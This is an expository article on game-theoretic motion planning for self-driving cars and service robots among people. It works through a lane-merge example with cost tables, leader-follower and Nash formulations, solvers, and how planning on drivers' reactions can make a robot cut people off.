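# Game-theoretic planning for robots that pursue their own goals around people without unduly harming them

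## Robots that share space with people and pursue their own goals

Game-theoretic planning chooses a robot's movements by treating the people nearby as decision-makers. The planning software models what each person is trying to do, predicts how they would react to each movement the robot could make, and uses those predictions to select a movement. Much of the research concerns self-driving cars, which merge, turn and queue among human drivers, but delivery robots on pavements and cleaning robots in airports face the same problem. All of these robots do a job for somebody while moving among people they do not work for.

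### Whose goal the robot serves

Some robots exist only to help the person in front of them. Dragan (2017), summarising several years of work at Berkeley in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argued that such a robot should optimise for what that person wants and treat its own goal as something it has yet to learn. In one of her group's experiments, a robot handed people an object to put down somewhere else. People tend to grasp an object in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm to put it down. The robot therefore held the object so that the comfortable grasp was also a good one for placing it. There was little to object to in this influence on people's behaviour, because it reduced their own discomfort.

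A robot car has the same objective as its passenger, as Dragan pointed out, but a different one from other drivers, who are trying to reach their own destinations. Similarly, a delivery robot shares its operator's objective but not those of the pedestrians it passes. When a robot and a person share a goal, any conflict between them is a mistake that better information about the person should clear up. But even if the robot car had perfect information about the driver in the next lane, they would still be in conflict because both cars need the same stretch of road. Worse, a planner could use a good model of how she reacts to take advantage of her.

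*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition from transport research: road users interact when their behaviour can be interpreted as influenced by the possibility that they are heading for the same space at the same time. By this definition, two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact, because the lights determine who goes. In congested traffic, Wang and colleagues note, the law forbids collisions but does not specify how a driver who needs a gap should cooperate or compete with others to get one. Drivers work this out mostly by watching each other move, and each driver's outcome depends on what both do.

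### Waiting too long and pushing in

Robots have traditionally planned around people by predicting where each person will go and then finding a path that avoids all the predicted paths. This treats people as moving obstacles. It works in light traffic, but in dense traffic, according to Dragan, it leads to cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops.

Roboticists call the extreme version the freezing robot problem: the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops where a person would have walked on. Better prediction does not solve this, as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains. Even if the robot knew the exact path of everyone in the crowd, those paths might leave no opening, and a robot that expects no cooperation would then have to stop or make a large detour. People get through crowds because others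 shift a little to let them in, and a planner that treats every path as fixed cannot represent that. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, described freezing as an ongoing challenge.

A robot can harm the people around it even by stopping. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of two cleaning-robot systems at work in a large European airport. They describe a "halting problem", which researchers had earlier found in self-driving cars. The machine stops for no visible reason, and people nearby cannot tell whether it is yielding to them. They stop too, then start moving at the same moment as the machine, and everyone is briefly stuck. Brown and colleagues also point to earlier field studies of delivery robots, which their operators present as fully autonomous. Bystanders did "accommodation work" for these robots, clearing space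 for them and adapting to their movement. In Tallinn, passers-by helped robots out of the snow.

Excessive caution can do more harm on roads. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless car from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Most involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious. In one case, a routing error put a car that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Because the incident began with faulty routing, it is weak evidence of how the car models other drivers, but it shows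 that a robot that stops can endanger people in other vehicles.

The opposite failure is to count on people giving way. A planner with a good model of human drivers will correctly predict that most of them brake when a car cuts in front of them. If its instructions mention only its own safety and progress, it will then rate cutting in as a good plan. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that as planners improved in this way, cars went from too conservative to too aggressive, cutting people off and inching forward at intersections to go first. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) attributes both failures to a mismatch between the robot's pace and that of the people around it, as when a car creeps across an intersection or a robot joins a stream of pedestrians too fast. On this view, the trouble starts well before a robot freezes. The paper cites one experiment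 in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze only at 0.55.

Waymo's cars have drawn complaints for being both too passive and too pushy. In WRVO's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said that the early cars always let a human driver go first when the two tied at a four-way stop. The company then deliberately made its cars "confidently assertive", reasoning that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and people have since seen some of them change lanes abruptly or without signalling. These reports don't establish that the cars plan on other drivers' reactions, and some pushy driving has a different cause. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a police car weaving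 across a California freeway to hold back traffic. The Waymo apparently failed to recognize the police manoeuvre, which is a different fault from exploiting another driver's willingness to brake.

### The vocabulary of the field

A *cost function* is a formula that scores an outcome for one party, where lower is better; it may cover delay, discomfort and collision risk. (Many papers use rewards, where higher is better. Flipping the sign turns one into the other.) Sun and colleagues gave their car a cost of roughly this form:

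cost = θ₁ · (v − v_limit)² + θ₂ · (jerk and steering rate) + θ₃ · (distance from the target lane) + θ₄ · Σ e^(−dᵢ)

Here v is the car's speed and dᵢ is its distance from the i-th nearby car. The last term is large when other cars are close and fades with distance. The weights θ determine the driving style. With a high θ₁, the car sticks to the speed limit even when that means squeezing past others, and with a high θ₄, it stays well away from them.

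Researchers cannot observe such weights directly in human drivers, so they estimate them using *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a cost function from observed behaviour by assuming that the behaviour roughly minimises it. Sun and colleagues took 100 camera-recorded lane changes on a California interstate, assumed that a path becomes exponentially more likely as its cost falls, and searched for the weights that made the recorded paths most probable. The assumption that drivers roughly minimise a cost is strong. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists distraction, confusion and rule violations as human behaviour that a model of rational drivers may miss.

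A *best response* is the action that gives a party its lowest cost, taking the other party's action as fixed. If a car is already halfway into a driver's lane, her best response is usually to brake.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions, one for each party, where neither party can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. Two cars that reach a four-way stop together have two equilibria: either car goes while the other waits. The waiting car would risk a crash by setting off, and the moving car would only lose time by stopping. The definition doesn't determine which car goes, and the same uncertainty leaves people and halting robots each waiting for the other to move.

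One solution is a *leader-follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits first and the other gives its best response. The 2026 survey describes this as a natural form for a robot car among reactive drivers, with the car as leader. The survey also offers some evidence that drivers think about how others will respond. Kita's model, which treats highway merging as a game, was better at explaining when people merge than a rule with a fixed minimum gap.

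*Influence* is the change in a person's behaviour caused by the robot's action. A planner that treats people as obstacles sets this change to zero. In a leader-follower game, the robot can choose its action partly for how the person will react. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, describes a planner whose cost functions lead the car to influence the human driver "in a beneficial way". Who benefits depends on what the designer put into the cost functions.

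*Receding-horizon planning*, or model predictive control, means planning a short stretch ahead, executing the first step and planning again. Sun and colleagues' simulated car planned ten steps of a tenth of a second each, executed the first and then replanned. Constant replanning makes up for much of the error in a robot's predictions. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 people solved route puzzles with a robot. The teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each stop the person reached than when it kept to its original plan.

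### A lane merge in numbers

This example resembles one of the scenes that Sun and colleagues simulated. A robot car is driving beside a human driver and has to move into her lane. The robot has four options, and the driver can either hold her speed or brake. In each pair, the first number is the robot's cost and the second is the driver's.

| Robot's action | She holds her speed | She brakes |
|---|---|---|
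| Cut in close | (30, 20) | (1, 6) |
| Cut in with a wide gap | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Merge behind | (5, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Make room so that she can change lane | (6, −3) | (7, 0) |

The numbers are invented for illustration. Zero means that she is as well off as she would be without the robot. The 30 and the 20 stand for a probable collision. The −3 means that she is better off than she would be without the robot, for instance because the robot slows down and keeps open a gap that other traffic would have filled.

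The row for the wide gap shows the mildest conflict. If she brakes, the robot's cost falls from 3 to 2 and hers rises from 1 to 4. Nobody is in danger, but the robot's small gain makes her worse off.

### What "unduly" leaves open

A robot that pursues its own goals around people cannot always avoid inconveniencing them. Even a car that joins the back of a queue delays whoever arrives next. We can still ask that the robot not harm or inconvenience people *unduly*, but the designer must define much of what "unduly" means.

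Measuring how much a robot harms or inconveniences a person requires a *reference case*, an imagined alternative to compare against. Sun and colleagues considered three: a world without the robot, a world in which the robot does everything it can for the person, and a world in which it carries on as before. The measured harm depends on which one is used. If the robot merges behind her and she holds her speed, her cost is 0, which is no worse than on an empty road but 3 worse than if the robot had made room for her.

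Someone then has to decide how much harm is too much. Sun and colleagues call the trade-off between courtesy and selfishness difficult to set, and the table makes it look easier than it is because it puts both parties' outcomes on one scale. In practice, there is no obvious way to weigh a passenger's lost seconds against a stranger's hard braking.

It is also unclear whose interests the robot should consider. Sun and colleagues had their robot show courtesy to one human driver. In a simulation with a third vehicle, when courtesy was given enough weight, the robot backed up to block that vehicle until the human driver had safely passed. They conceded that it is difficult to be courteous to everyone on a real road with many people about. The people in the pickup truck near the Golden Gate Bridge were in the next lane, so a planner that considered only the cars directly behind the stopped Waymo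 would have left them out.

For now, the companies and engineers who build the robots decide all this. Sun and colleagues suggested that designers could make cars more courteous than human drivers, particularly when no passenger is on board. They were wary of using IRL to copy human drivers, since we may not want a car to optimise for the way people drive. Waymo chose assertiveness for its fleet. Other drivers have no say in these decisions. According to research summarised in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026), they expect an autonomous car to be aware of their intentions, act predictably and behave in ways they can recognise, and they may refuse to accept such cars on the road if it does not.

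## Writing the encounter as a game and choosing how the person responds

The lane-merge table gives each party a single move, but a real merge takes several seconds, and both cars steer, accelerate and brake throughout. To plan for it, the designer has to specify how the situation changes from moment to moment, what each party wants, and how the modelled driver responds to the robot. With the same table, the robot will cut in close, leave a wide gap or make room for the driver, depending on which response the designer chooses.

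### The two-player game

Dragan describes an encounter between a robot and a person as a dynamic game, which is a game played over a series of time steps. At each step, the *state* x records the situation: the robot's state x_R, the person's state x_H and the state of everything else, x_W. In the lane merge, x_R and x_H would each contain a car's position, heading and speed. The two parties choose their *controls*, u_R and u_H, such as steering and acceleration. The *dynamics*, f, then give the next state:

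x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

Each party adds up its costs over all the steps:

C_R = Σ c_R(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t); θ_R)

C_H = Σ c_H(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t); θ_H)

The parameters θ_R and θ_H include weights like those that Sun and colleagues estimated from recorded lane changes. For example, θ_H might include a weight for how much the driver dislikes braking. The parameters are private, so the robot and the driver do not necessarily know each other's.

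*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) models human drivers in Washington, D.C., as players in such a game. Each car's motion depends only on its own steering and acceleration, so the drivers affect one another only through their costs, which rise when two cars get too close.

The researchers fitted ten private parameters to each of 819 recorded vehicles, including the driver's preferred speed and reaction delay. The fitted game reproduced the recorded positions with an average error of one metre. For 96 held-out vehicles, they gave the model only each car's route and the average parameters for its type of manoeuvre, and the error was 7.42 metres.

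Few of the recorded drivers came close to hitting crossing traffic, so the recordings also revealed little about how strongly drivers avoid such conflicts, a parameter that matters a great deal in an emergency. When Khakpour and colleagues simulated tighter conflicts, 43% ended in a collision. The rate fell to zero once they set the conflict and steering weights based on safety and comfort targets and increased the penalty for contact.

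### Why not assume that people solve the game?

Dragan gives three reasons not to predict the driver by solving the game and assuming that she has solved it too. First, the computation is intractable. The lane-merge table has eight combinations of actions. If both parties faced the same choices at each of ten steps, there would be more than a billion possible sequences, and real steering and braking vary continuously. Second, when the parties have different goals, the game has many equilibria, and finding them all would not reveal which one the person was playing. Third, people do not make everyday decisions this way, so the predictions would be poor even if the other two problems were solved.

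*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) lists similar obstacles and adds that there can still be multiple equilibria when the players share a goal. Two people carrying a table through a door can turn it either way, as long as they both choose the same way. Without some signal, neither can know which way the other will choose.

Better algorithms have weakened the first reason since 2017, at least for encounters between a few cars, but they don't address the other two. Researchers have therefore tried simpler models of how people respond. In the formulas for these models, a capital U stands for a party's whole sequence of controls, and "argmin" means the choice that minimizes a cost.

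### People as moving obstacles

The simplest model predicts the person's path, Û_H, and assumes that nothing the robot does will change it:

U_R = argmin C_R(U_R, Û_H)

If the planner predicts that the driver will hold her speed, it only needs the first column of the table. The robot's costs there are 30, 3, 5 and 6, so it chooses the wide gap, which gives her a cost of 1. She fares fairly well under the crude model in this case, because a robot that predicts nobody will brake has no reason to try to make her brake.

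The model fails in crowds when the predicted paths leave no opening and the robot freezes. It can also make a robot move erratically. Lo, Alkoby and Stone explain in *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces* that a planner that treats people as part of the environment has to keep changing its route as they move, so the robot moves awkwardly and people cannot interact with it confidently.

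In two studies, modelling how drivers react to one another made predictions slightly more accurate. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 92 recorded highway merges. In its baseline, each driver treated the others as obstacles that kept to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as selfish players who reacted to one another reduced the prediction error by 5%. Khakpour and colleagues compared their game with a version in which each driver planned against fixed predictions of the others, and the game was more accurate by 0.33 metres. Both figures are averages over whole stretches of driving, though, and two cars may compete for a gap for only a second or two of that time.

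### People as teammates

At the other extreme, the planner can treat the person as a perfect teammate who wants exactly what the robot wants:

(U_R, U_H) = argmin C_R(U_R, U_H)

The robot now chooses plans for both itself and the driver to minimize its own cost, as if it could steer both cars, and expects her to carry out her half. In the lane merge, the robot's lowest cost in the table is 1, so it cuts in close and expects her to brake. She would incur a cost of 6 so that the robot could avoid a cost of 3.

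The result changes if the team's cost is the sum of both parties' costs. The lowest total in the table is 3, when the robot makes room and the driver holds her speed. Calling the driver a teammate therefore doesn't determine what the robot will do until the designer specifies whose costs the team is trying to reduce. Khakpour and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which all the drivers minimised the total cost. It predicted real drivers slightly less well than the game did, by 0.32 metres.

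The teammate model is more plausible when people actually share the robot's goal. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) reports the online experiment with route puzzles that Dragan later summarised. Each person worked with an on-screen robot to complete five or six tasks at different locations as quickly as possible, and some tasks needed both of them to be there at once. The analysis included 196 of the 234 participants, since most of the others had failed attention checks.

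The robot computed the best joint plan and assumed the person would follow it. One version kept to this plan unless the person's choices made it unworkable. A second version made a new joint plan each time the person reached a location, and its teams finished 0.52 seconds faster on average. A third version guessed where the person was heading and replanned before they arrived. This saved another 0.47 seconds, even though the guess was wrong about 27% of the time. Participants also gave higher ratings to the robots that adapted.

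So a robot can still be useful when its assumption about people is false. Liu and colleagues attribute this to replanning, which limits the damage because after each thing the person does, the robot finds the best joint plan from there. But their participants only clicked on destinations while the software moved their figures, and a wrong guess delayed the team by a fraction of a second. A robot car that cuts in close, expecting the other driver to cooperate by braking, may not have time to replan if the driver doesn't.

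A variation on this model keeps the shared goal but assumes that the person is short-sighted. At each step, she does whatever looks best at that moment:

u_H(t) = argmin c_R(x(t), u_R(t), u_H)

The robot looks further ahead than the person and chooses the plan with the lowest total cost given her short-sighted reactions. Dragan's handover robot used this model to choose how to hold out an object. Short-sightedness makes no difference in the lane-merge table because that table has only one decision. The model would fail with someone who thinks ahead and has already planned an awkward grasp for a good reason.

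### People who respond to the robot's plan

The driver in the next lane is not on the robot's team. For cases like hers, Dragan and her colleagues gave the person a separate cost function and assumed that she gives her best response to the robot's plan:

U_H(U_R) = argmin C_H(U_R, U_H)

The robot then chooses the plan that will be best for itself after she has responded:

U_R = argmin C_R(U_R, U_H(U_R))

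This is a leader-follower game with the robot as leader, and the group used it in its 2016 driving experiments. In the lane merge, the planner first computes the driver's response to each of the robot's four options. She brakes if the robot cuts in close, because braking costs her 6 and holding her speed would cost her 20. She holds her speed in the other three cases. Given these responses, the robot's costs for its options are 1, 3, 5 and 6, and it cuts in close because that option has the lowest cost.

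The model assumes that the person can see what the robot is going to do. Lo and colleagues object that people and robots act at the same time, so each knows only what the other has done so far. Because people take time to react, they respond to even older information. Khakpour and colleagues' model fitted recordings of drivers significantly better when it let drivers respond to where other cars had been up to three seconds earlier. But because delays differ between people, giving each new driver the average delay for her group raised the prediction error from 7.42 to 7.66 metres.

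The model also assumes that she treats the robot's plan as settled. It cannot represent a driver who speeds up to close the gap because she expects the robot to back off. It also cannot represent someone who meets the same delivery robot every morning and learns its habits. Nikolaidis and colleagues modeled that kind of adaptation. In their model, the person remembers the last few steps, guesses which joint plan the robot is following and may switch to it, with a probability that depends on how adaptable she is. In another of their models, people can learn from the outcomes of the robot's actions, and the robot may fail on purpose to teach them.

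### People as equal players

In many traffic situations, as Schwarting and colleagues point out, it is unclear who is leading and who is following. They treat the parties as equals. The driver responds to the robot, the robot adjusts to her response, and this continues until neither wants to change. The resulting pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium:

C_R(U_R, U_H) ≤ C_R(U′_R, U_H) for every other plan U′_R the robot could choose

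C_H(U_R, U_H) ≤ C_H(U_R, U′_H) for every other plan U′_H she could choose

The lane merge has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody chooses at random:

- **The robot cuts in close and she brakes, at costs of 1 and 6.** The robot has no cheaper option when she brakes, and holding her speed would cost her 20.
- **The robot leaves a wide gap and she holds her speed, at costs of 3 and 1.** The robot's other options would cost it at least 5, and braking would cost her 4.

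In another equilibrium, the robot and the person both choose at random. The robot cuts in close with probability 3/17, and the person holds her speed with probability 1/28. Both happen in about one merge in 160, and a collision is then probable.

The robot prefers the first pure equilibrium and the driver prefers the second. If each acts on its own preference, the robot cuts in close while she holds her speed, and the costs are 30 and 20. Bansal, Xu and colleagues studied this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020), using two simulated robot arms that had to move objects around the same small space. Their planner finds the equilibria and chooses between them using a social norm and the other party's behaviour so far. The norm favours the equilibrium that gives either party the lowest cost, so the party with the shorter path to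 its goal tends to go first. The norm wouldn't settle the lane merge, because the lower of the two costs is 1 in both pure equilibria.

With simulated people, the planner had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative. But when six real people took turns controlling the other arm, it caused more safety stops (where the simulation halted the arms just before a collision) than a selfish planner that always chose the equilibrium best for the robot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the participants learned to keep out of the selfish robot's way because it always did the same thing, and that they found the adaptive robot harder to anticipate. The robot could also act faster than the participants, and six people are too few for firm conclusions. Still, an adaptive robot may be harder for people to adapt to, and none of the formulas so far accounts for this.

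Another approach is to let the designer decide how to choose among equilibria. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) built a search algorithm that selects an equilibrium using an overall objective supplied by the user. If that objective were the lowest total cost, the algorithm would select the wide gap in the lane merge, where the total is 4, over the close cut-in, where it is 7.

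### People who sometimes choose badly

A noisily rational person usually chooses what is best for her, but not always. The probability of each response falls exponentially as its cost to her rises:

P(U_H | U_R) ∝ exp(−β · C_H(U_R, U_H))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the planner scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Liu and colleagues call β a rationality index. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases her choices get closer to a perfect best response. Many papers leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1. IRL often uses the same formula, as in Schwarting and colleagues' work.

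The robot chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. If β is 1, the chance that the driver fails to brake for a close cut-in is less than one in a million, so the robot cuts in close. If β is 0.1, she fails to brake about one time in five. Cutting in close then has an expected cost of 6.7, compared with 2.6 for leaving a wide gap, so the robot leaves the wide gap. The robot's choice changes when β is about 0.2, where she would fail to brake roughly 6% of the time. The designer's estimate of β can therefore determine whether the robot cuts her off. The robot's choice also depends on the scale of her cost function, since doubling all of her costs has the same effect as doubling β.

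The formula gives serious mistakes a much lower probability than minor ones. That is reasonable for a driver who slightly misjudges a gap, but wrong for one looking at her phone, because she is as likely to miss a dangerous cut-in as a harmless one.

### Who leads and who pays

Now suppose the driver commits first instead of the robot. If she commits to braking, the robot will cut in close and her loss will be 6. If she commits to holding her speed, the robot will leave a wide gap and her loss will be 1. She therefore holds her speed, which leads to the second equilibrium.

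When the robot leads, it does better by 2 and she does worse by 5, even though the cars, the road and everyone's preferences are the same. Whoever chooses which party leads is therefore choosing who ends up worse off, even if the choice looks like a technical detail of how the software predicts people.

The next table also shows what would happen if the driver held her speed whatever the robot did, perhaps because she had not seen it. The robot's cost again comes first.

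| What the planner assumes about her | Robot's choice | Costs if she gives her best response | Costs if she holds her speed regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| She holds her speed | Wide gap | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| She wants the lowest cost for the robot | Cut in close | (1, 6) | (30, 20) |
| She wants the lowest total cost | Make room | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| She follows the robot's lead | Cut in close | (1, 6) | (30, 20) |
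| She leads | Wide gap | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| She is noisily rational, with β = 0.1 | Wide gap | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The assumptions that give the robot its best result also put both the robot and the person at risk of the worst one. Some situations have a natural leader. Schwarting and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where the first car to arrive goes first. A lane merge has no such rule, so a designer who makes the robot the leader there is giving it priority without that justification.

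### Computing a solution

A computer can check every combination of options if there are few enough. Bansal and colleagues generated eight possible movements for each arm, simulated all 64 pairs and looked for equilibria. This quickly becomes impractical with more parties, since five parties with eight movements each have 32,768 combinations. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* instead uses a particle swarm, a random search in which candidate solutions drift towards the best ones found so far. The search took less than 50 milliseconds with 160 strategies for each party.

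Another method is to alternate best responses. The computer fixes the robot's plan and finds the driver's best response, then fixes her plan and finds the robot's best response, repeating until neither plan changes. Here, the robot's initial plan determines who gives way. If that plan is to merge behind, she holds her speed, the robot switches to the wide gap, and the process stops at one equilibrium. If it is to cut in close, she brakes, and the process stops at the other equilibrium.

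Schwarting and colleagues note that alternating can take too many steps to be practical. Some procedures of this kind never finish. Suppose the robot plans to cut in close, she plans to hold her speed, and both revise their plans at the same time. The robot switches to the wide gap just as she decides to brake. Each then finds that the other has given way, so the robot goes back to cutting in close, she goes back to holding her speed, and the cycle repeats forever.

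A third method avoids solving the driver's problem over and over. It replaces her problem with the mathematical conditions that her best response must satisfy. Suppose the robot moves a distance a into her lane, she brakes by an amount b, and her cost is (a − b)² + b². The first term penalises her for braking too little and the second for the discomfort of braking. Her cost is lowest where its slope with respect to b is zero:

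2b − 2(a − b) = 0, so b = a/2

The planner can now replace b with a/2 in the robot's cost function and only has to choose a. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this idea to problems with limits, such as a maximum braking force or a minimum distance between cars. In a leader-follower game, the planner adds the follower's conditions to the leader's problem. For equal players, Schwarting and colleagues combine all the players' conditions into a single problem and solve it.

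But a slope of zero doesn't guarantee a minimum. The top of a mountain pass is level too, but the ground falls away on two sides. At a similar *saddle point* in a game, the software may report an equilibrium even though one party could do better by changing its plan slightly. The planner would then predict that the driver will do something she has an obvious reason not to do.

*Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) presents a solver that tests for this by checking the curvature as well as the slope. In simulated highway merges, the standard method often stopped at points that failed the test, especially with more cars. The new solver adjusts its steps to move away from many saddle points and, if necessary, restarts from a new random guess. With up to ten starting guesses, all of its solutions passed the test with two to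 seven cars, and 98% passed with eight.

Even a solution that passes is only a *local* equilibrium, meaning no small change would help either party. A large change might help, and there may be other equilibria. In Khakpour and colleagues' model, different equilibria can correspond to different cars going first, and the starting guess helps determine which one the solver finds. Their solver started from a guess in which every driver ignored the others, and a programmer who chose a different guess might change who yields.

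Solvers also differ in what each party treats as fixed. Zhang and Tsiotras compute *open-loop* equilibria, in which each party treats the other's sequence of controls as fixed, so the robot cannot plan on changing what the driver does. Khakpour and colleagues compute *feedback* equilibria, in which each party treats the other's way of reacting as fixed. A robot using this kind of solution can plan on the driver slowing down as it moves over, so it can deliberately use its influence on her. Both are called Nash equilibria, so a designer who wants to limit the robot's influence needs to know which one the software computes.

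Receding-horizon planning works with any of these methods. It corrects for many surprises, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen cost function. If the car's cost function omits her braking, replanning won't account for it either. The car may also start to merge and then pull back if successive solutions reach different equilibria.

### Solving the game in real time

Khakpour and colleagues' solver takes 2.1 seconds to solve a typical interaction. That is fast enough for a traffic simulator, but a car that replans ten times a second has only a tenth of a second to find each solution. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) identifies similar limits in two established solvers. PATH, the standard choice for this type of problem, was not designed for real-time use, and ALGAMES, which was designed for dynamic games, does not scale well as the number of players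 grows.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, save time by spreading the calculation over successive time steps instead of solving the whole problem at each one, so the solution improves while the car is moving. They also restrict themselves to potential games, in which a single function falls whenever any party lowers its own cost by changing its plan. Parties that improve their plans one at a time therefore never return to an earlier combination of plans, but the restriction limits the cost functions a designer can use. Their method ran in real time in a simulated intersection.

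Zhang and Tsiotras tested their solver on four miniature race cars, which overtook each other on a tight track without colliding. Each plan covered 20 steps and typically took less than 130 milliseconds to compute. In a second paper, *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), they write that controlling more than four agents in a fast-moving task "remains elusive". Bansal and colleagues argue that this may matter less on a highway, because a car there only needs to consider its effect on a few others nearby.

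The race cars also had the advantage that a single solver planned for all four, so they all followed the equilibrium it selected. A robot car in traffic will not have this advantage, because a human driver chooses for herself and the robot learns her choice by watching what she does.

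## How planning on people's reactions makes a robot selfish

In the leader-follower version of the lane merge, the robot cuts in close because it predicts that the driver will brake. Compared with leaving a wide gap, this lowers the robot's cost by 2 and raises the driver's by 5. The planner has both cost functions, but it uses the driver's only to predict her reaction, so it disregards her loss when choosing what the robot does.

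### Her costs serve only to predict her

In the leader-follower game, the planner uses the person's cost function, C_H, only to work out her best response. It then ranks the robot's options by the robot's cost function, C_R, alone.

Her costs in the table affect the robot's choice only through the reaction they lead it to predict. If braking for a close cut-in cost her 19 instead of 6, she would still brake, because holding her speed would cost her 20, and the robot would still cut in. If we added 1,000 to both of her original costs in that row, she would be far worse off whenever the robot cut in. But braking would still cost her 14 less than holding her speed, so the robot would still predict that she would brake, and it would cut in. In general, adding to C_H any term that depends only on the robot's action does not change the robot's behaviour. The robot therefore ignores every harm she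 cannot reduce by reacting, such as the fright of seeing a car swing towards her.

"Selfish" here describes the robot's cost function and doesn't imply hostility. The robot avoids hitting her because a collision would add 30 to its own cost, but it ignores costs that fall only on her.

### The influence gradient

Real cars can steer and brake by any amount, so a planner usually starts with a rough plan and improves it through small adjustments. For each adjustment, it needs to know how the robot's cost changes when the robot changes its action slightly. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her Berkeley dissertation, derives this gradient for a robot car beside a human driver. Written with costs, and with a star marking her best response, it has two parts:

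dC_R/du_R = ∂C_R/∂u_R + (∂C_R/∂u_H) · (du_H*/du_R)

The direct part, ∂C_R/∂u_R, is how the robot's cost changes with its own action if her action stays the same. The rest comes from her reaction, and is the effect of her action on the robot's cost multiplied by her sensitivity, du_H*/du_R, which is how much she changes her action when the robot changes its own. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle sets her sensitivity to zero and keeps only the direct part.

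Her sensitivity is hard to calculate because her response is itself the solution to an optimisation problem, and usually no formula gives it directly. Sadigh obtains it by implicit differentiation, which rests on the implicit function theorem. At her best response, the slope of her cost with respect to her own action is zero:

∂C_H/∂u_H (u_R, u_H*(u_R)) = 0

This is true whatever the robot does, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as u_R changes. Differentiating it with respect to u_R gives

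(∂²C_H/∂u_H²) · (du_H*/du_R) + ∂²C_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

du_H*/du_R = −(∂²C_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · (∂²C_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

The second derivative ∂²C_H/∂u_H² measures how sharply her cost rises as she departs from her best response. If it is large, she will barely change her controls in response to the robot. The mixed derivative measures how much the robot's movement changes what she gains by braking. For a whole sequence of controls, both are matrices. The formula holds only if the cost function is smooth, the second-derivative matrix is invertible and the driver has not reached a limit, such as braking as hard as her car allows.

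The small braking problem from the previous section can serve as an example. The robot moves a distance a into her lane, she brakes by an amount b, and her cost is (a − b)² + b². The second derivative with respect to b is 4 and the mixed derivative is −2, so her sensitivity is 2/4, or one half. This agrees with the earlier answer, b = a/2. Now suppose the robot's cost is

C_R = (2 − a)² + 2(a − b)²

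The first term penalises the robot for stopping short of its place in the lane, and the second for crowding her. The outcome depends on how the robot plans. In every row below, she gives her best response to what the robot actually does.

| How the robot plans | Distance into her lane (a) | Her braking (b) | Robot's cost | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It assumes she will not brake | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
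| It plays a Nash equilibrium | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| It leads and plans on her reaction | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

At a = 1, the direct part of the gradient is zero. If she didn't react, the robot would lose as much from crowding her as it gained in position by moving in slightly further. The part that comes from her reaction is −2 × ½ = −1, so the robot's cost still falls as it moves in, but only because she brakes.

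The robot stops at a = 1.33, where moving further would no longer lower its own cost. Her cost is still rising there. If the robot stopped 0.1 earlier, its cost would rise by only 0.015 and hers would fall by about 0.13, but a planner that minimises C_R alone will still choose a = 1.33.

### Cars that made drivers slow down

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a simulated car that planned this way (*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, 2016). The car needed a driver's cost function, and Sadigh's dissertation describes how the group learned one. One person drove in a simulator among automated cars on precomputed routes. IRL then estimated weights for five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars.

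The planner used gradients to search for the robot's best plan and replanned at every step. The model assumes that the driver can foresee the robot's plan. Sadigh defends this assumption by arguing that the planning horizon was short enough for a driver to extrapolate the robot's movement. She also says that the model would fail in adversarial settings.

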